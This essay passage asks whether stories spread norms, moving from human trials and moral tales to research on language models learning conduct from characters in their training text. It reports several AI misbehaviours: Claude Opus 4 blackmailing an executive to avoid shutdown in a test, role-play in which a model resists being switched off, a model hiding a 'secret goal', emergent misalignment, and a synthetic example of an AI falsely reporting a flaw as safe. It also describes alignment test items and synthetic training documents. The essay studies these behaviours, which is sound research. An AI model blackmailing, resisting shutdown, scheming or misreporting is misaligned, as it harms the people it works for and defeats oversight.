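Stories meant to change behaviour can have no effect or an unintended one. Rahmani and colleagues cite a trial with African American smokers in which a DVD of people talking about quitting had no effect. The appendix to *The Persuasive Effects of Narrative Entertainment* describes a Tanzanian television series about entrepreneurs, tested with more than 2,000 pupils from 43 secondary schools. The series made viewers more interested in business but discouraged them from investing in schooling.

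It is also unclear whether a story persuades better than a plain message with the same information. In 14 direct comparisons, stories had an average advantage of 0.23 standard deviations, but the interval (−0.13 to 0.60) includes zero. Rahmani and colleagues suggest that the main advantage of stories may be that people choose to watch them.

La Ferrara (2015), in *Mass Media and Social Change*, explains the trade-off with a simple model. More educational content makes each hour of viewing more useful but less enjoyable, so people watch for fewer hours. Suppose a lightly educational drama attracts five hours of viewing a week and does 0.2 units of good an hour, for a total of 1. A preachier version that does 0.3 units an hour but attracts only three hours and twenty minutes does no more good in total. The best amount of teaching is therefore small but not zero.

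Producers can change behaviour without meaning to teach anything. The Brazilian network Rede Globo made its soap operas to attract viewers, and 72 per cent of their leading female characters under 50 had no children. La Ferrara and two colleagues compared places that received Globo's signal at different times between the 1960s and the 1990s. Women in areas with the signal had fewer children, and the difference was about as large as the expected effect of 1.6 more years of schooling. The signal did not reach areas at random, and watching television in the evening may itself have kept birth rates down. But parents in those areas also named children after the characters, which suggests that the stories had some influence. So stories told mainly to entertain may still change what listeners regard as normal.

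### Paying towards a nuclear power plant

Few of these trials used economic games to measure cooperation. In *Narrative influence on support of a public policy*, de Lint, Roßmann and Vostroknutov (2024) had participants in the Netherlands play one, a public goods game, for real money. Contributions stood for taxes to build a nuclear power plant that would make everyone's electricity cheaper.

Before playing, 150 people read one of two short stories set in a bleak future, one about climate change and the other about dependence on foreign energy. On average, readers contributed 77% of their money, compared with 65% and 67% in two control groups of 150 who read no story. The two stories raised contributions equally.

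This result seems to count against the coordination argument, because people read the stories alone, online, and then gave up money in a game where expecting others to contribute more does not make contributing profitable. But the stories were about why nuclear power is useful, so readers may have decided that this particular plant was worth paying for. The result would then be weak evidence about whether stories make people more cooperative in general.

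The design also allows other explanations. The experimenters ran the three groups one after another and did not assign people to them at random. Each person in the first control group had 2 euros to play with, while everyone else had 1. Shortly before the last group played, the Dutch government approved new nuclear plants. Contributions barely differed between the two control groups, however. No group read an unrelated story, so we cannot separate the effect of these stories from that of reading any story. Readers may also have guessed what the experimenters wanted.

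Forty-five people played both before and after the stories were introduced, and their average contribution did not change. De Lint and colleagues suggest that these people may have remembered their first choice and repeated it, and they take this consistency as a sign that readers were not simply trying to please the experimenters. It is also a reason for caution about the stories' effect, because these were the only people whose behaviour was measured both with and without a story.

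### Moral tales for children

Adults often tell children stories in the hope of making them better people. *Can Classic Moral Stories Promote Honesty in Children?* (2014), by Kang Lee, Victoria Talwar and colleagues, describes a test of whether such stories make children more honest, with 268 children aged three to seven. Each child had to guess what a toy was from its sound. The experimenter then told the child not to peek at the next toy and left the room for a minute. Many children peeked. When she came back, she read the child a story and asked whether the child had peeked.

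Children who heard "Pinocchio" or "The Boy Who Cried Wolf", in which liars suffer for lying, lied about as often as children who heard "The Tortoise and the Hare", which has nothing to do with honesty. Children who heard the story of the young George Washington, who is praised for admitting that he cut down his father's cherry tree, told the truth more often. When the researchers rewrote that story to dwell on the bad consequences of lying, it no longer made children more truthful.

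This counts against the idea that a tale about a punished wrongdoer, such as the story of the thieving Koio, deters wrongdoing by itself. But these children had broken a rule before they heard the story. A tale in which a liar suffers may remind a child that adults punish, which is a reason to keep quiet, while the Washington story suggests that it is safe to confess. The children may have been responding sensibly to the consequences they expected. Telling the story before the temptation would test deterrence more directly.

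Nicole Larsen, Kang Lee and Patricia Ganea tested sharing in *Do storybooks with anthropomorphized animal characters promote prosocial behaviors in young children?* (2018). They read children aged four to six a picture book about sharing that had either human characters or animals dressed and behaving like people. A third group heard an unrelated book. The children could give away some of their stickers before and after the reading. Those who heard the book with human characters gave more afterward, while those who heard the animal version or the unrelated book gave less.

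The four tales that Agta elders told Smith and colleagues were all about animals or heavenly bodies. If young children everywhere learned as little from animal stories as these Canadian children did, such tales would be a poor way to teach sharing. But the experiment tested the effect of only a single reading, and Agta children may learn more because they hear the tales repeatedly, with adults present who can explain them.

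Children also often miss the lesson a story is meant to teach. The psychologist Darcia Narvaez and her colleagues gave moral stories to third-graders, fifth-graders and adults and asked them to pick out the intended lesson, or another story with the same lesson. The third-graders, who were about eight or nine, seldom could. The fifth-graders did better and the adults better still, even after the researchers accounted for how well each group had understood the events. A child can follow what happens to the hunter who hid his meat without concluding that hunters should share.

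A child might still copy a character without being able to state the moral. But copying carries over less easily to new situations, since a child who has learned to share stickers like the girl in the book may not think to share lunch. The sharing and honesty results would also be more convincing if other laboratories had repeated them with larger groups and retested the children weeks later.

### Fiction and empathy

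Experiments give limited support to the common belief that novels improve us in a more general way, by giving us practice at seeing things from other people's points of view. In 2013 the psychologists David Kidd and Emanuele Castano reported that reading a short piece of literary fiction improved people's ability to judge emotions, usually from photographs of eyes. Other researchers could not reproduce the effect. A 2018 meta-analysis of 14 experiments did find a small benefit, but when the comparison groups were analyzed separately, fiction had a clear advantage only over reading nothing.

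Wimmer, Currie and colleagues (2022), in *The Effects of Reading Narrative Fiction on Social and Moral Cognition*, ran two more careful experiments. They compared fiction with true stories and with non-narrative non-fiction, all about people. In the first experiment, 340 participants read a short passage. In the second, 104 participants read a whole book over a week and were tested before reading, just after and a week later. The tests included eye-tracking, whose results are harder to fake than answers to a questionnaire about one's own kindness.

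Neither experiment found a difference between the three kinds of reading in social or moral thinking. The second had only about 35 readers of each kind of book, so it could easily have missed a small benefit. Even so, the case for fiction as general moral training now looks weak. The results matter less for the view that stories spread norms, because that view requires only that listeners learn what people expect in a particular situation. For example, Rwandans could learn from *Musekeweya* to speak up at a meeting without getting better at reading faces.

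### The experiment still missing

No trial has randomly assigned people to hear the same story either privately or publicly, and with or without sanctions. Such a trial could use the four-player public goods game. Players would first hear a story about villagers who confront a man for keeping back his share. In some groups, each player would listen through headphones without knowing what the others were hearing. In the others, all four would listen together in silence, so that discussion could not explain the result. Half the groups in each condition could then spend tokens to punish free-riders. Further groups would hear an unrelated story under the same conditions.

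If stories work by changing private convictions, this one should raise contributions by about the same amount in every condition. If only sanctions matter, contributions should depend on whether players can punish and not on which story they heard. The coordination view predicts that the public telling should help most in groups that can punish, because contributors who share the cost of punishment need to count on one another. Without punishment, players still earn the most by keeping their tokens, however the group heard the story. In a stag hunt, the public telling should help even without punishment.

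A village version of the experiment would show whether the effect lasts. Researchers would randomly assign villages to hear a drama over a loudspeaker or receive it on CDs, which would remove the doubt about Quialana's hills. Half the villages in each group would also get a new way to report offenders or take them before a local court. After a year, interviewers would return to ask people what they expected of their neighbours and what they thought was right. They could also record whether the people who promoted the drama lived by its message, since such credibility-enhancing displays may matter as much as the plot.

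Such a trial would need about 1,250 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of 0.11 standard deviations, the average in field studies. It would need more if researchers assigned whole villages to listen together instead of assigning each listener separately, because neighbours tend to give similar answers.

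## The view that language models take their conduct from the characters they read about

Researchers can control the text a language model trains on much more closely than anyone can control the stories a child hears. Several groups have used this control to test whether a model picks up its conduct from the characters in that text.

### From predicting a line to playing a character

The argument starts with what a language model needs to represent to predict a story. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example that a pretrained Claude model helped to write. Linda wants David, a former colleague, to recommend her for a senior job, and doesn't know that he wants it himself. He gives her a lukewarm reference. To predict this, a reader needs some idea of what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. A language model needs to represent much the same things to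 give the word "lukewarm" a high probability.

Pretraining pushes a model towards such predictions. Parameter changes that capture David's motives reduce the model's penalty, so they tend to last. The training text contains an enormous number of real and invented speakers, and by the end of training the model can continue the words of senators, swindlers, nurses and talking robots. Researchers call these characters personas. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (Minder, Moskvoretskii et al., 2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay the same across one speaker's texts.

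A pretrained model can already act as an assistant if the prompt looks like a conversation with one, but many characters could be giving the replies. Post-training narrows the range. Marks and colleagues suggest asking, for each training example, what sort of person would give that answer, and expecting training on it to make the assistant more like that person.

In one version of this view, the model treats training examples as evidence about who the assistant is. Suppose a model assigns a 95 per cent probability to the assistant being an honest programmer and 5 per cent to it being a malicious one. When a user asks for ordinary code, the honest programmer would leave a security hole 1 per cent of the time and the malicious one 50 per cent of the time. One training example with a hole raises the probability of malice to 72 per cent, and a second raises it to 99 per cent. If the user had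 asked for insecure code, perhaps to teach a class, both programmers would have written it and the probabilities would not change.

Marks and colleagues think this version is somewhat too strong, but real models do behave a little like this. After training on insecure code, some models express a wish to harm people or take over the world, which researchers call emergent misalignment. This doesn't happen when the training prompts explicitly ask for insecure code. Marks and colleagues compare training with such prompts to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches the child acting rather than bullying.

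The clues to a character can also look harmless. In a 2026 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi of the 80,000 Hours Podcast, the researcher Owain Evans discussed a model trained on preferences that matched Adolf Hitler's, such as a favourite soup and composer. After training, the model identified itself as Hitler.

Example conversations can't cover every situation. Where post-training gives no guidance, this account predicts that the model will do what its training text suggests such a character would do. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, call this starting tendency the alignment prior, which they define as the distribution of aligned and misaligned behaviour that a model draws on, before post-training, when a prompt tells it to act as a particular persona.

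For an AI assistant, the nearest characters in the training text are other AIs, and many of those in fiction are villains. Marks and colleagues wrote the opening words of Claude Opus 4's private reasoning, "I should be careful not to reveal my secret goal of", and the model continued with "making paperclips". An AI that wants to make as many paperclips as possible is a stock example in writing about AI risk, and it is hard to see how post-training could have encouraged that goal. The example shows that the model took this detail from such writing, but because the opening words already presented the assistant as a schemer, it doesn't show that the model would have taken that role unprompted.

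### Simulators and self-fulfilling prophecies

Marks and colleagues credit earlier writers for this account, including the pseudonymous janus, whose 2022 essay "Simulators" describes a language model as something that can run many characters without being any one of them.

In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Anthropic researchers estimated which training passages had most influenced particular outputs, including role-play in which a model resisted being shut down. For a model with 52 billion parameters, an influential passage described a robot that is told to fetch coffee and disables its own off switch to make sure it succeeds. For a model with 810 million parameters, the passage came from a role-playing game and only shared some phrases with the output.

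The researchers concluded that the models were imitating text, not planning to survive. They acknowledged that their method could have missed planning learned from many passages, because no single passage would stand out. The coffee robot also comes from a discussion of AI risk, so even here the influential text was closer to an argument than a story.

In March 2025 Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, posted *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*, which argues that a powerful model is more likely to adopt bad goals if it is trained to predict articles about how powerful models will probably have bad goals. A reader suggested testing this by training a small, already trained model on such articles. The reply was that similar evidence already existed, and that it would be more interesting to mix the articles into the pretraining text.

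Turner nevertheless called self-fulfilling misalignment "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. He had noticed that much of the bad behaviour researchers find in models closely matches what people had predicted online. The predictions may have been right, researchers may look only for behaviour they already expect, or the predictions may have helped to cause the behaviour. Anthropic blamed its own publications for one case, in which Claude 4 sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI during training, drawn from transcripts the company had released with its research.

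### Good and bad AIs in the training text

Tice and colleagues ran the test that the reply to Turner's reader had asked for. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens (words or fragments of words) of web text, followed by a midtraining stage of 50 billion tokens. They compared four versions:

- an unfiltered model, trained on the text as it came;
- a filtered model, whose training text had lost most of its discussion of AI;
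- a model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave badly;
- a model trained on the unfiltered text plus synthetic documents about AIs that behave well.

In the last two, about 1 per cent of the training text consisted of synthetic documents, written as research papers, news reports, lectures, textbook chapters, science fiction and film summaries. In one about bad behaviour, an AI that checks another system's code finds a security flaw but reports that the code is safe, because an audit might restrict what it can do. In one about good behaviour, an AI finds a gap that would let it keep access to a system after losing permission, and reports the gap.

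The test had 4,174 questions, each with an aligned and a misaligned option. In one, an AI designing its successor must choose whether to make it faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote 2,671 of the questions from articles and podcasts about AI safety, and the synthetic documents described situations similar to those in these questions. Claude wrote the other 1,503 from a textbook, and Tice and colleagues did not use these when they produced the documents.

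The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned option. The figures from before post-training are for prompts that identified the model as an AI, and those from after post-training are for models given the instruction "You are an AI assistant."

| Model | Article questions, before post-training | Textbook questions, before | Article questions, after | Textbook questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
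| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% | 41% | 39% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 26% |
| Misaligned examples added | 51% | 40% | 27% | 19% |
| Aligned examples added | 9% | 6% | 12% | 10% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect before post-training, and that effect carried over to the textbook questions. Adding bad examples had only a small effect on the article questions and none on the others. Picking options at random would score 50 per cent, so the 45 and 51 per cent in the first column are close to guessing and are poor evidence that either model had learned to play a villain.

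All four models then went through the same post-training, on about 2.15 million example conversations and 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The model with added good examples still chose misaligned options much less often than the others. Even when the instruction described the assistant as "helpful, honest, and harmless", that model chose the misaligned option on the article questions 9 per cent of the time, against 34 per cent for the unfiltered model.

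The model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one, at 27 per cent against 41. If models simply became like the characters in their training text, it should have been the worst of the four. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may help post-training identify and suppress it. This fits the view that pretraining supplies the characters and post-training chooses among them, since a model that can represent a villain clearly may be easier to train not to act like one. But the score of the model given extra bad examples had already fallen sharply early in midtraining, while the proportion of bad examples was unchanged, and nobody has explained why.

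The timing of the bad examples also mattered. When Tice and colleagues added them only in the last 1 per cent of training before post-training, the model chose the misaligned option on 73.5 per cent of article questions, far more than chance. After post-training it still did so on about 48 per cent, more than the unfiltered model did. So bad examples can do lasting harm, at least when they are added late.

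### How much of the effect comes from stories

Tice and colleagues showed that what a model's training text says about AI can change how the model answers questions about AI, but they did not show that it learned from stories. The documents included fiction, papers and news reports, and the results do not separate the effect of fiction from that of the other forms. The filter was also crude, flagging 9.3 per cent of the pretraining documents, including technical articles on machine learning as well as anything that mentioned HAL 9000 or Skynet. The filtered model's better score therefore cannot be attributed to the absence of fictional villains.

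A side experiment used only fiction during midtraining on filtered text. One set of 5,219 stories put kind AIs into old novels, for example by giving Huckleberry Finn a steadfast AI companion. Another set of 28,872 stories featured a virtuous character identified only by an invented label. Both sets improved the models' choices much less than the main synthetic documents did.

This doesn't show that stories teach badly, because the main documents described situations like those in the test, while the stories mostly described gentler ones and spent many of their words on scenery and plot. To isolate the effect of narrative, researchers would have to tell the same events once as a story and once as a plain report of equal length.

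The misaligned option in the test is usually obvious. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 chose it less than 1 per cent of the time when told to be helpful, harmless and honest, and 99 per cent of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. The test therefore shows which role a model is playing, but not how it would act over a long task with real tools. Tice and colleagues could afford only one training run per version, at about $35,000 each. They also found that the good examples gave no protection against emergent misalignment. All four models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after further training on bad medical, financial or sports advice.

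Minder and colleagues tried to shape a persona without telling stories about it. They took about a tenth of their pretraining documents and added short first-person comments in which an assistant judges what it has just read by a written set of principles. Models trained with these comments from the start made safer choices in moral dilemmas unlike anything in the training. Adding the comments only at the end of pretraining did not have this effect, but it made models better at resisting users who tried to trick them into giving harmful answers.

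Tice and colleagues, by contrast, found that adding good examples late in training gave most of the benefit. Their late documents described situations close to the test questions, while Minder and colleagues' dilemmas were further from the training text. Perhaps a model can learn particular cases late but needs longer to acquire values that apply to new ones. The dilemma result is good evidence that personas matter, but it provides no evidence that plot does.

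In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) studied models that had become misaligned after training on bad advice. They looked for features (patterns of internal activity that correspond to recognisable ideas) that were more active in these models. Artificially strengthening one such feature in a well-behaved model made 62 per cent of its answers misaligned, compared with at most 35 per cent after training on bad advice. The researchers then searched a million web documents for text that activated these features, and found recurring tales of villains and domination.

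When Vetter and colleagues trained models further on those human-written documents, the models did not reliably become misaligned, so the support for the view that bad conduct comes from bad characters may be weaker than it looks. Training on questions and answers that another model had written from the same material did make them misaligned. A story about a tyrant may give the model little evidence about how the assistant behaves, while an answer in the assistant's turn of a conversation is direct evidence. If so, stories help supply the characters, but the model has to learn from something else which one it is.

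### The argument over science fiction

The dispute became public in May 2026, when Anthropic claimed that internet text about evil AI had caused some of Claude's bad behaviour. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the test at issue, in which Claude Opus 4 monitors email at an invented company and learns that an executive who is about to shut it down is having an affair. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) notes that models from across the industry sometimes resorted to blackmail in such tests.

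In *Anthropic’s focus on hyperstition*, a critic of the company argues that its evidence does not show that stories about AI were the cause. "Hyperstition" here means the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The critic offers other explanations that fit the same facts:

- The model may have drawn on stories in which humans blackmail each other, with itself in the part of the disgruntled employee.
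- The scenario may have prompted blackmail by its construction, since an affair that turns up in the inbox just before a shutdown has little other purpose in the plot.
- Reinforcement learning may have given the model a weak tendency to seek power.

Only the last of these challenges the wider view that models take their conduct from characters. A model that copies a human blackmailer, or follows the cues of a thriller, is still drawing on stories. The critic accepts that models learn from characters in pretraining but objects to blaming one genre. One defender of Anthropic replied that the company's explanation is plausible because training on positive stories had reduced the bad behaviour. But that training would also have reduced it if any of the other explanations were correct. In October 2026 the news site Silicon Canals corrected a report that had presented science fiction as the proven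 cause.

*Misgeneralization of Fictional Training Data as a Contributor to Misalignment* proposes an easy test of whether dramatic cues matter. Researchers would use either thrilling or flat language to describe an AI that is about to be replaced, then ask a model either to write a science-fiction story about it or to predict what would really happen. If the thrilling version produced more sabotage even in the realistic predictions, habits learned from fiction would be carrying over to other tasks. The test covers only what a model predicts in a hypothetical case, so it could not show what caused the blackmail.

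Some critics doubt that stories matter much for more capable systems. A machine that can plan could work out that staying switched on helps with almost any goal, just as a model can discover how to cheat on a programming test by looking at the code. The critic of Anthropic makes this argument and adds that trusting a very powerful AI to stay in one good character would be reckless, since pretraining teaches models to switch easily between millions of characters. Experiments on small models that choose between two options cannot refute that objection.

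Personas do not explain everything about present models. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, the assistant's preferences affected what the model wrote as the user. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was given a text in which a user promises to toss a coin, with heads meaning that Claude will get a problem about dice and tails that it will have to plan the poisoning of a city's water. When the model continued the user's words, it gave "heads" a probability of 88 per cent and "tails" 1 per cent. Across many versions of this test, the same model before post-training had usually given the two about equal probabilities.

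A single evil persona is also too simple an explanation of emergent misalignment. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) reports that models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports tips behaved harmfully and described themselves as misaligned. Other models, such as those trained on insecure code, could behave harmfully while identifying themselves as aligned. If these models are playing a character, it may be one who lies or is deluded, but an explanation that fits any combination of behavior and self-description predicts little.

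### How models resemble human listeners

Among the views about human stories, this mechanism is closest to the one Smith and colleagues defend, in which stories spread norms by showing how good and bad members of the group behave. In the sticker experiment, young children shared more after a book about human characters but not after one about animals. Similarly, Tice and colleagues' stories about a virtuous character with an invented label reduced misaligned choices when the prompt told the model that it was that character. Children and models may both learn most from characters whose role they can take on, but so far the evidence is one small study and one side experiment.

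The comparison fits only part of Smith and colleagues' argument. In their account, a story also works because listeners know that their neighbours have heard it, and a model in pretraining has no neighbours to count on or fear. In Bicchieri's terms, an alignment prior resembles an empirical expectation without the matching normative expectation. A person who hears many tales about hoarders can conclude that hoarding is common and also that everybody despises it. A model can learn to predict both the hoarding and the contempt, but it may still hoard if the character it is playing would.

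Stories exaggerate the number of villains, and models also have less opportunity than people to correct for this. A pretrained model cannot check whether most AIs behave like HAL 9000, so developers who want to correct that impression have to add examples of AIs that behave well. These examples can be uneventful because developers, unlike human storytellers, do not have to hold an audience's attention. In Tice and colleagues' experiments, the documents with the least plot worked best.

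## The view that language models learn norms by a different route

Children and language models may both learn from characters in stories, but a child hears those stories from people she lives among and has to get along with afterwards. Some researchers think this difference makes the likeness superficial. They argue that a model may describe a norm well without having learned it the way a member of a group does.

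### A child and a model compared

A girl in a forager camp might hear a story about a hunter who hid a haunch of meat, while a language model is trained on the same story as one passage among billions.

| | Child in a camp | Model in pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| Who tells the story | A relative or neighbour | Countless authors, many of them unnamed |
| Judging the teller | She sees whether he shares his own meat | It can compare the text only with other text |
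| Who else heard it | Her neighbours, sitting beside her | Nobody |
| After a violation | Mockery, anger, perhaps no meat | Nothing, since it only predicts what others do |
| Dependence on the group | She needs it for food and company | None |

Many children now get their stories from books and films made by strangers, so for them the contrast is smaller than the first two rows indicate. But these children still grow up among people who react to what they do. Post-training gives a model something like consequences, and a deployed model may meet people who object to its conduct, but both come after it has read nearly all the stories it will learn from.

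### Why prediction does not favour the hero

In the earlier example of a camp where hunters shared their meat 99 times out of 100, about a third of the stories about meat concerned a hoarder. A model trained on these stories might have to predict whether a hunter will share his meat or hide it. If it gives hiding a probability of one third, its average penalty is 0.64. If it gives hiding 1 per cent, the true rate in the camp, the penalty rises to 1.54. Training therefore pushes the model towards the frequency in the stories, which is far higher than the rate in the camp.

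The model's penalty falls further if it can tell the two kinds of hunter apart. If a hunter's earlier remarks let it give the right outcome a 90 per cent probability every time, the penalty drops to 0.11. The penalty is the same whether the hunter is generous or greedy, so this training teaches the model to recognise each character but gives it no reason to prefer either. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, note that a short instruction can make a model act like a righteous person or a psychopath, and that another instruction can change it back.

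The girl's reason to copy the generous hunter comes from outside the story: she wants her neighbours to like her and feed her. A model gets the equivalent of that reason mainly from post-training. Those who think models take their conduct from characters can accept this and still point out that adding examples of well-behaved AIs improved the choices of Tice and colleagues' models even before post-training. So text can make one character more likely than another, but only because somebody chose the text for that purpose.

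### No audience and no reputation

A model in pretraining is like the households in Quialana that heard the radio drama on a CD, except that it has no neighbours at all. It can still learn which stories people have in common. Thousands of passages mention Pinocchio's nose without explaining it, which is good evidence that readers know the tale. The model is like a foreigner who has read that every child in some country knows a certain fable, and who can use this to predict what people there will do even though nobody there is relying on him.

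A model also does not acquire a reputation while it trains, so no one trusts it less for predicting a swindler's lies. Leibo and colleagues observe that even in use, a chatbot often has no information about who its user is, or whether it is addressing one person or a crowd. Its developer has a reputation to protect and may retrain the model after complaints, but then the developer, not the model, is responding to disapproval.

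### Normative competence

The legal scholar Gillian Hadfield argues that knowing a list of norms is not enough, because groups keep changing their norms and rarely write them all down. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, she, Rakshit Trivedi and Dylan Hadfield-Menell define normative competence as the ability to detect sanctions, work out which behaviour provoked them and adjust one's own conduct.

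Their account starts with punishment. A group needs a shared way of classifying acts as punishable or not, and bystanders who will punish those acts, if only by mocking the offender or refusing to deal with him. If it has both, self-interested people will mostly comply. Small forager groups classify behaviour by talking about it, as the Ju/'hoansi do when they complain about one another. Larger societies also have courts and legislatures.

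Suppose an AI agent chooses suppliers for a shop, and many people on social media accuse one supplier of not paying its taxes. The agent's instructions mention only price, quality and reliability. To act appropriately, it has to predict how the community would regard buying from that supplier now, and whether a court's verdict would change that. It cannot learn this from any story in its training text. Hadfield and her co-authors also want AI agents to help enforce norms, for example by refusing to deal with firms that flout the law, because otherwise people who trade mostly with machines would have less reason to follow norms.

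### What silly rules reveal

Some norms seem to have no practical use. Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield (2018), in *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment*, call these "silly rules" and take an example from the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows, use only dark feathers and keep the arrows warm in smoke. On nine hunting trips they carried 402 arrows but used only nine, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. An AI that learned arrow-making by watching these men but kept only the steps that help an arrow fly would break their norms.

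Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that silly rules help people find out whether their group still enforces the important ones. In their simulations, pairs of group members repeatedly meet an outsider who may break a rule against one of them while the other looks on. The outsider obeys if the bystander is someone who punishes violations. When the rule is important, the targeted member gains 1 if the outsider obeys and loses 1 if he doesn't, so belonging to the group is worthwhile only if more than half its members are punishers. When the rule is silly, nobody gains or loses from the outsider's choice, but the members still learn whether the bystander punishes.

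This information is most valuable when members are unsure of one another. In a settled group, members might begin as if they had seen 30 punishers and 20 non-punishers, and so estimate that 60 per cent of the group punishes. Seeing one more non-punisher lowers that estimate only to 59 per cent. In a shaken group, they begin with the same estimate but as if they had seen only 1.2 punishers and 0.8 non-punishers. A single non-punisher then lowers it to 40 per cent, which is low enough to make leaving look sensible. Silly rules let members observe many more bystanders before they risk much.

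When nine in ten encounters involved silly rules, and signalling a willingness to punish was only a small burden, about 75 per cent of the shaken groups still existed after 250 time steps, with an average of 50 of their original 100 members. With fewer silly rules, even the surviving groups lost most of their members. When the share of punishers really had fallen to 40 per cent, groups with many silly rules broke up sooner, which was better for their members. In settled groups, silly rules were only a burden, and groups with many of them collapsed if that burden was heavy enough. *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) extends the silly-rules argument to agents that learn by trial and error.

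A language model trained on texts about the Awá may learn that their arrows should have dark feathers. But it cannot learn from an old description whether anyone still laughs at arrows with bright feathers, which a newcomer would need to know to judge how firmly the group enforces its other norms.

### The theory of appropriateness

Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, also treat sanctions as central to norms. They begin with conventions, which are patterns people repeat because of precedent, such as answering the telephone with "hello". If all your memories were of people answering with "duck duck duck", you would say that instead. In their theory, a behaviour becomes a norm when people encourage it through a convention of approval or disapproval that is shared widely enough to bind strangers.

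A sanction need not reach the offender. If you tell your friends that the president has behaved appallingly, the president may never hear of it, but your friends learn what people like them expect of a president. Leibo and colleagues put this in terms of memory. An actor is sensitive to sanctions if

*p*(act | memory that others disapproved) < *p*(act | same memory without the disapproval).

By this definition, the girl who hears about the hoarder has learned from a sanction although nobody has sanctioned her. It seems to follow that a model can learn from the tale in the same way. The theory gives opponents of the analogy only partial support, because it describes people as completing patterns much as language models do. It also includes the conjecture that newcomers to a group will adopt its norms if they recognise what counts as a sanction and complete patterns much as the members do.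 Bicchieri's definition is stricter, since it requires people to prefer to follow the rule because of what they expect of others.

The theory does point to a difficulty for models, however, because a model has to infer which group it is dealing with before it can apply a precedent. The girl's memories come mostly from one camp, while a model's training text contains precedents from thousands of groups that disagree with one another.

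### Models as newcomers

In *NormGym*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models adopt a group's norms as newcomers. They placed a model in a simulated café, shop or similar setting where the other agents were subject to an invented norm, such as which door to leave by. A red X appeared on anyone who broke it. The model had 200 steps to work out the norm, then had to complete tasks in new situations without breaking it.

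Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 55.3 per cent of the tests and GPT-5.6 Sol in 44.0 per cent. When the researchers told GPT-5.6 Sol the norm, its score rose to 90.7 per cent, so it could usually follow the norm but often failed to discover it. The models' beliefs improved most after their own violations, less after other agents' violations and hardly at all after watching agents comply. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol believed that it had to keep its distance from members of other social groups. Other agents made 173 moves that would have broken such a rule, all without penalty, but GPT-5.6 Sol kept this belief until it received a red X itself.

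Human participants said they had relied mainly on watching others, or on both watching others and learning from their own mistakes. They scored 88 per cent, but this figure is inflated because it counts only the best performance on each norm. Stronger models may also close the gap with humans.

Another experiment, in *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026), tested what newcomers copy by having a small model join a discussion of difficult exam questions. The other participants shared their reasoning only if the newcomer's messages followed their unstated norm, for example by including a smiley face. Otherwise they answered "No response." A second model studied earlier discussions and edited the newcomer's messages. When individual participants also had habits that nobody enforced, such as writing in lower case, the newcomer copied those along with the norm.

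Children also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms. But Wynn and colleagues cite an experiment in which preschool children copied fewer of these actions when copying had a downside. The models did not become more selective. When the researchers limited messages to 200 words and gave the other participants habits such as opening with a sonnet, the newcomer's accuracy and compliance with the real norm both fell steeply.

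NormGym provides some contrary evidence. Li and colleagues took eight norms that GPT-5.6 Sol had mastered and gave all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. The model never mistook the habit for the norm and kept a perfect score on six of the eight. A red X identifies the offender immediately, whereas a refusal to talk leaves a newcomer to guess which part of its message caused the refusal. Models may therefore respond to sanctions well enough when the cause is clear but struggle when they have to infer it, as people in a camp often must.

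### Libraries rather than learners

A more radical objection is that a model does not learn norms at all. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare large models to writing, library catalogues and markets, which let people use what others have found out. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is drawing on thousands of earlier applicants. Storytellers have long passed on information through invented characters such as the spider Anansi, a trickster of West African folklore, and listeners know that these characters aren't real. Farrell and colleagues regard chatbots as more recent characters of this kind. Shalizi (2025), a co-author, calls language models "a new form of information retrieval".

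If this view is right, asking whether a model has learned to share is like asking whether a library has. The comparison explains why a model can describe the egalitarian norms of foragers as easily as the privileges of feudal lords. It works less well for a model that acts, for example by choosing suppliers, because a library does nothing similar. In an experiment by Marks and colleagues, Claude predicted that a coin toss would favour the task it preferred. Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi nevertheless argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it is a category error to treat models as if they were developing into self-motivated agents.

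*Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) argues that agents differ from instruments because they respond to norms, and that systems built on optimisation can only follow rules. A high score on NormGym would not refute this, because a model could get one by working out a rule and applying it. But much human conduct could be produced the same way. Unless the argument implies some difference in behaviour, it is relevant to whether we should call a model an agent but has little bearing on how far we can rely on it.

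### Whether models can judge their sources

According to the table, a model can compare a text only with other text, but this is enough for it to learn that some sources are more reliable than others. In *Implicit meta-learming may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) trained a model on statements that linked made-up names to famous people, such as "xyz is Cleopatra". Each statement began with one of two random strings. The training data also included questions and answers about the made-up names. The answers always agreed with statements that began with the first string and always contradicted those that began with the second.

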